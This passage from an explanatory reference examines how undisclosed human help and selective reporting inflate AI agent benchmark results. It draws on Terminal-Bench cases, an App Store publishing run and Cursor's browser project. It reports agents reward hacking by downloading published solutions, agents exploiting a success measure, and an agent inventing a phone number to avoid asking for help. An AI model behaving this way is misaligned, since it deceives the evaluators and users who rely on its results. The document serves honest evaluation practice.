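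| After merging | A colleague fixes the crash a week later | The faulty change still counts as a success |

Some of these actions are reasonable. If a power cut broke the test database, repairing it keeps the outage from affecting the agent's result. But if the agent broke the database, the same repair hides a failure. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the report includes the cause.

### How 40% becomes 55%

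Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 40 of them alone. A person then repairs its work on another 15, and the team reports that the agent completed 55%. A rival agent completes 48 of the same tasks with no help:

| | Completed alone | Completed after human repair | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped agent | 40 | 15 | 55% |
| Rival | 48 | 0 | 48% |

The helped agent appears to be 7 points better than the rival, but its unaided success rate is 8 points lower. If u is the unaided success rate and h is the share of failures that people repair, then:

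```
reported rate  =  u + (1 − u)h

Helped agent:  0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55
Rival, with the same help:  0.48 + 0.52 × 0.25 = 0.61
```

People repaired 15 of the helped agent's 60 failures, or 25%. If they had repaired the same share of the rival's failures, the rival would have reached 61% and kept its lead.

The error matters most to someone who plans to leave the agent unsupervised. On 100 similar tasks, they would expect 45 failures and get 60. A team with someone available to make the same repairs could find 55% the more useful figure, as long as the report also gives the time those repairs took. At 20 minutes each, 15 repairs would take five hours.

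A team can also raise the score without touching the agent's work. The table starts from the same unaided rate of 40%:

| What the team does | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Reports one attempt at every task | 40% |
| Leaves out 20 tasks that the agent failed | 50% |
| Runs the whole benchmark five times and reports the best total | About 46% on average |
| Attempts each task three times and counts it if any attempt passes | 78% |

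The last two figures assume that every attempt at every task has an independent 40% chance of success. If the agent always solves the same 40 tasks, repeating the benchmark does not raise its score. Allowing several attempts is a legitimate way to measure an agent's best performance, and the 78% is misleading only if readers take it for the result of a single attempt.

### Answers in the harness

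An audit by the research group DebugML found that leading submissions to Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark of command-line tasks, had received answers through their harnesses. In the cases in an earlier section, agents looked for published answers themselves. When the harness instead puts an answer into the context before the first step, the agent doesn't have to do anything suspicious and appears to solve the task quickly.

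Terminal-Bench has since published its own list of cases, which includes an older one from the first version of the benchmark:

| Submission | What happened, according to Terminal-Bench | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OB-1, first version | The developers changed the time limits | They resubmitted with the correct limits |
| OB-1, later | The developers stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | Removed from the leaderboard; the developers apologised publicly |
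| Pilot | The set-up gave the agent each task's folder of tests | Removed and invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | The agent downloaded solutions and put them in its AGENTS.md file | The affected attempts now score zero |

DebugML describes ForgeCode's harness as supplying the answers, whereas Terminal-Bench writes that the agent fetched them from the internet while constructing its instruction file. The agent had the answers in its context either way, but who was responsible depends on how they got there. This is human help if a developer wrote them into the file, but if the agent found them, it is another case of an agent copying a published fix.

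Terminal-Bench's new policy depends on that distinction. It defines reward hacking as a model exploiting a loophole, most often by finding a solution online, and gives the affected attempt a score of zero. It defines cheating as a submitter altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. For cheating, the policy removes the whole submission, and the benchmark's team then decides whether the developers may submit again.

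The Pilot case shows why the definition doesn't depend on intent. According to the benchmark's team, the developers said they had copied the test folders by accident when they adapted code from their own CI system. Even if the copying was accidental, a score from an agent with access to the tests is unreliable.

Developers must now submit a trajectory for every passing attempt. An automated judge will check these for signs of reward hacking, and developers can challenge its findings. The team also automatically scans for altered settings and relies on others to report cheating that the scans miss.

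An answer that appears in an instruction file should be visible in the agent's trajectories. It may be harder to find there if the agent's program handles it internally, as a program with encrypted solutions could. Passing trajectories also don't show how many complete runs a team made before choosing one to submit.

General advice can be hard to tell apart from help with a specific task. "Run the tests before you finish" would help on almost any project. A developer who has studied a benchmark's failures might add "install the compiler before starting the build". This is sensible advice in general, but the developer may have chosen it because three of the benchmark's tasks need it. Terminal-Bench's rule against task-specific information clearly covers a stored solution, but it is less clear whether it covers an instruction like this.

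Help with the set-up may also leave an agent's ranking unchanged. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the older OB-1 case, in which the developers gave the agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. Terminal-Bench withdrew the score, which had apparently put OB-1 first. When the developers resubmitted with the correct limits, OB-1 again scored highest. The extra time therefore hadn't decided its position, but nobody could have known that from the original score.

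### An evaluation that reported its interventions

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear account of human help. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, which includes signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and waiting for a review.

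The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness for long-running tasks, and had broad control over a virtual Mac. The researchers told it that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help. It could freely hand over some obstacles, such as the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors.

It took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. During the run, people intervened five times:

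| Cause | What people did | Did the researchers count it against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive windows, such as those for two-factor login | Handled the login steps that the agent couldn't | No |
| The researchers had to approve the app's release, to comply with Apple's policy | Gave approval | No |
| OpenClaw's background process crashed | Restarted it | No |
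| The agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier | Suggested reusing them | Yes |

The paper doesn't count four of the five interventions against the agent, but it lists only three causes for those four, so the table has four rows. A web version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, mentions both approving two-factor login and logging in to the developer account, which may account for the extra intervention. Neither version gives the time of each intervention, though the researchers have released the agent's logs. Their report is still much more informative than saying that the agent published an app "with minimal help".

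The reasons people intervened affect how a reader should interpret the result. Under this reference's definition of unaided success, the run counts as a failure because people intervened. That would be a harsh verdict on the agent, since Apple's rules made most of the interventions necessary. But reporting only "one intervention" would leave out four occasions when the agent could not have continued without a person. A company planning to automate the process would have to provide for all five interventions.

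Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that attributing the crash to the infrastructure was a judgement call. Because they report the crash separately, a reader who disagrees can count two avoidable interventions instead of one.

The effect of the advice about the login details is also uncertain. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent searched its records and instead found a key that gave it access to Apple's system without a login. It then went back to checking on the review. The suggestion may have helped only by prompting the agent to search again. The researchers would have needed a second run without the suggestion to know whether the agent would have recovered alone.

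An agent can ask for less help and still do worse work. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking the researchers, who didn't notice until they reviewed the logs. The researchers suspect that telling the agent they were counting its requests may have encouraged this. Asking would have been the right thing to do, but it would have added another intervention to the agent's record.

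They also report that setting up the machine, accounts and logging before the run took about eight hours of people's time and $50 in model costs. Two practice runs exposed faults in the set-up, and both stopped before submitting anything to Apple. A reader who knew only about the 45 minutes might assume that anyone could get the same result by typing a request.

### When guidance decides the outcome

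An agent can succeed with human help at a task it fails alone. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked Claude Code and Codex to train a small neural network to act as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, producing solutions that exploited the measure of success. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the resulting network could carry out multi-step calculations that weren't in its training data.

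Papailiopoulos reported both conditions, so readers can see what the guidance changed. If he had published only the guided run as "Claude Code trains a computer", readers would have overestimated the agent even if every technical claim were correct. The experiment is too small to show how much guidance usually helps.

A project can also disclose that a person took part without showing how much they contributed. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites. The rebuild reportedly covered 94% of the original's programming interface and cost about $1,100 in model usage. Kapoor and colleagues, who surveyed ten such projects, classify the human role in this one as collaborative, but the $1,100 doesn't include the engineer's time. Other programmers pointed out that the project relied heavily on Vite, an existing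 build tool, and on tests that people had already written. An agent building an equally large program without existing tests would face a harder task.

### Cursor's web browser

Cursor's browser project is harder to assess, because the company made a strong claim of autonomy and critics then found that the code didn't build. In January 2026, Cursor announced that its agents had written a browser called FastRender. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works" and claimed that the agents had run for a week without human intervention.

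Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible for the system, told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that people can stop a run once it has started but cannot send it new instructions (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at the same time, with planning agents creating tasks for other agents to carry out. Lin's account supports the claim that nobody steered the agents during the week, although it is Cursor's own description of its system.

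Two days after Cursor's post, a critic tried to build the browser and got 34 errors, according to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). Recent CI runs had failed, and the critic went back through 100 commits without finding one that built cleanly.

These failures are good evidence that the published version didn't work, but they don't show that anyone secretly helped the agents. They may be slight evidence against secret help, since a person who stepped in during the week would probably have fixed the build early. Lin told Willison that the system deliberately tolerated small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed down thousands of agents. Other agents usually fixed such errors a few commits later. This tolerance could explain why many commits failed, but it doesn't show that the browser had worked at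 some other point.

Lin answered the criticism on the forum Hacker News under the name wilsonzlin. He wrote that the harness could temporarily leave the code incomplete, and that the code was in that state when Cursor published its post. He said he had since merged a newer version that fixed the build and CI problems. Willison then followed newly added build instructions and got a working browser window.

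A reader asked whether an agent had made the repairs alone, Lin had directed it, or a person had made them. Under a comment by wilsonzlin, somebody linked to a commit that seemed to involve Cursor's agent. The critic noticed several usernames in the project's history, including one that often belongs to a person logged in to a rented server. Another reader explained that an entry like that usually means only that nobody had configured Git on the machine. None of this establishes who made the repairs.

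Even if a person made the repairs, that wouldn't contradict the claim about the week-long run, because they came after it. But anyone who successfully built the later version was testing the agents' week of work plus repairs by an unknown author, which limits what a working browser proves about the agents. Cursor could have avoided the confusion by marking the exact version the agents had produced at the end of the run.

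The other dispute was about the phrase "from scratch". Critics found that FastRender used existing libraries, including parts of Servo, another browser engine, and Taffy, a layout library. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen nearly all of the libraries themselves and that his instructions hadn't specified which parts they should write. On Hacker News, he agreed that the agents should have written some of those parts and said that work to remove the libraries had begun. He rejected the claim that the agents had only connected existing code, because they were also developing the text, painting and page-structure systems.

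Libraries contain other people's work, so using them affects how much the agents built, even though it isn't human help during a run. Lin also disclosed that the browser's JavaScript engine had started as a copy of his own earlier parser project, which a reader who took "from scratch" literally wouldn't have expected. He doesn't say how much of that code remained or whether he had written it by hand.

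Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, credits the system with "the vast majority of the commits" to the browser. Lin is describing the whole project, while Truell's claim was about one week of it, so both can be true. Kapoor and colleagues classify the human role in the browser project as limited to setting it up. No available evidence shows that anyone at Cursor secretly intervened during the week, but the public record isn't detailed enough for an outsider to confirm that nobody did.

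### Repairs after the agent has finished

In ordinary work, developers often keep changing an agent's code after its run ends. A merge rate can hide this work, because a project may accept a pull request only after someone has revised it. METR's reviews showed that even a patch that passes its tests can need more human work before a project accepts it.

People can keep repairing an agent's code after it is merged. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging code, which records what a program is doing so that developers can investigate faults. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the agents' logging code. That is a share of the repairs, not of the agents' changes. If 1,000 changes led to 40 repairs, people would have made 29 of them. The share could be different for other kinds of code.

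The project's history records these repairs, but they become undisclosed help when someone reports how much code the agents merged and leaves out how much of it people later had to fix. A company could avoid this by rechecking each change after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and recording whether a person had to correct it. It would still have to separate corrections from ordinary development, since a developer may edit correct code to add a feature.

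Tan and colleagues found that people in real coding sessions also often change files while an agent is working. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with helping the agent, and the users had no reason to report them. But a company that counted such sessions as tasks its agent had completed could easily credit the agent with human work without anyone meaning to deceive.

### How common is undisclosed help?

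There is no good estimate of how often undisclosed human help distorts reported results. Terminal-Bench names three agents whose results it had to correct, but doesn't report how many submissions it examined with equal care, so we can't tell whether three is most of them or a small fraction. Investigators also tend to look hardest at the highest scores, so the cases they find may not be typical.

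Some kinds of help are also much easier to detect than others. An answer in a harness's instruction file leaves evidence that others can find. A hint typed into a private session may leave no evidence in the published result, and a failed run that a team never mentions leaves none. The known cases may therefore overrepresent answers in harnesses relative to hints and discarded runs.

Incomplete reporting is easier to measure than hidden help. In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or a report of cost and capability together. When the record of interventions is missing, readers have to rely on the word of the people who ran the experiment, who often work for the company that sells the agent. A missing record doesn't mean that people helped,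 and Cursor may have run its agents exactly as it described.

### What a report should record

A useful record has to cover all attempted runs as well as each intervention. For the agent in the worked example, it could begin like this:

```
Tasks attempted:        100 (full list attached; none removed)
Runs per task:          1
Earlier practice runs:  2, on other tasks
Completed alone:        40
Completed with help:    15
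Not completed:          45

Intervention 1 of 15
Task:    Product page crashes when a product has no scores
Time:    10:42, after the agent's first patch
Cause:   The patch still crashed on a review with no score
Action:  A developer typed "What if every score is missing?"
Effect:  The agent moved its check, and the tests then passed
```

The totals let a reader calculate the unaided rate of 40% and the assisted rate of 55%. They also show whether the team dropped tasks or chose among runs. The entry for each intervention lets readers judge whether it was incidental. The time of the intervention helps too, because a hint before the first attempt is different from one after the agent has failed. If the team edited the patch directly, the record should include that edit.

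The effect of the help is the hardest part to establish. In the example, the tests passed after the hint, but the agent might have found the fault anyway. A team could test this with Huang and colleagues' method by continuing the run from the same point with and without the hint, preferably several times each because the agent might succeed or fail by chance. Doing this for every small intervention would take too many runs, so a team may have to write "effect unknown" and count the task as assisted.

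Kapoor and colleagues also recommend releasing the logs so others can check the account. Logs should show a hint typed into the session, but they may not record an edit somebody makes in a text editor after the run. If the harness automatically saved the agent's final patch, anyone could compare it with the patch the team submitted for grading.
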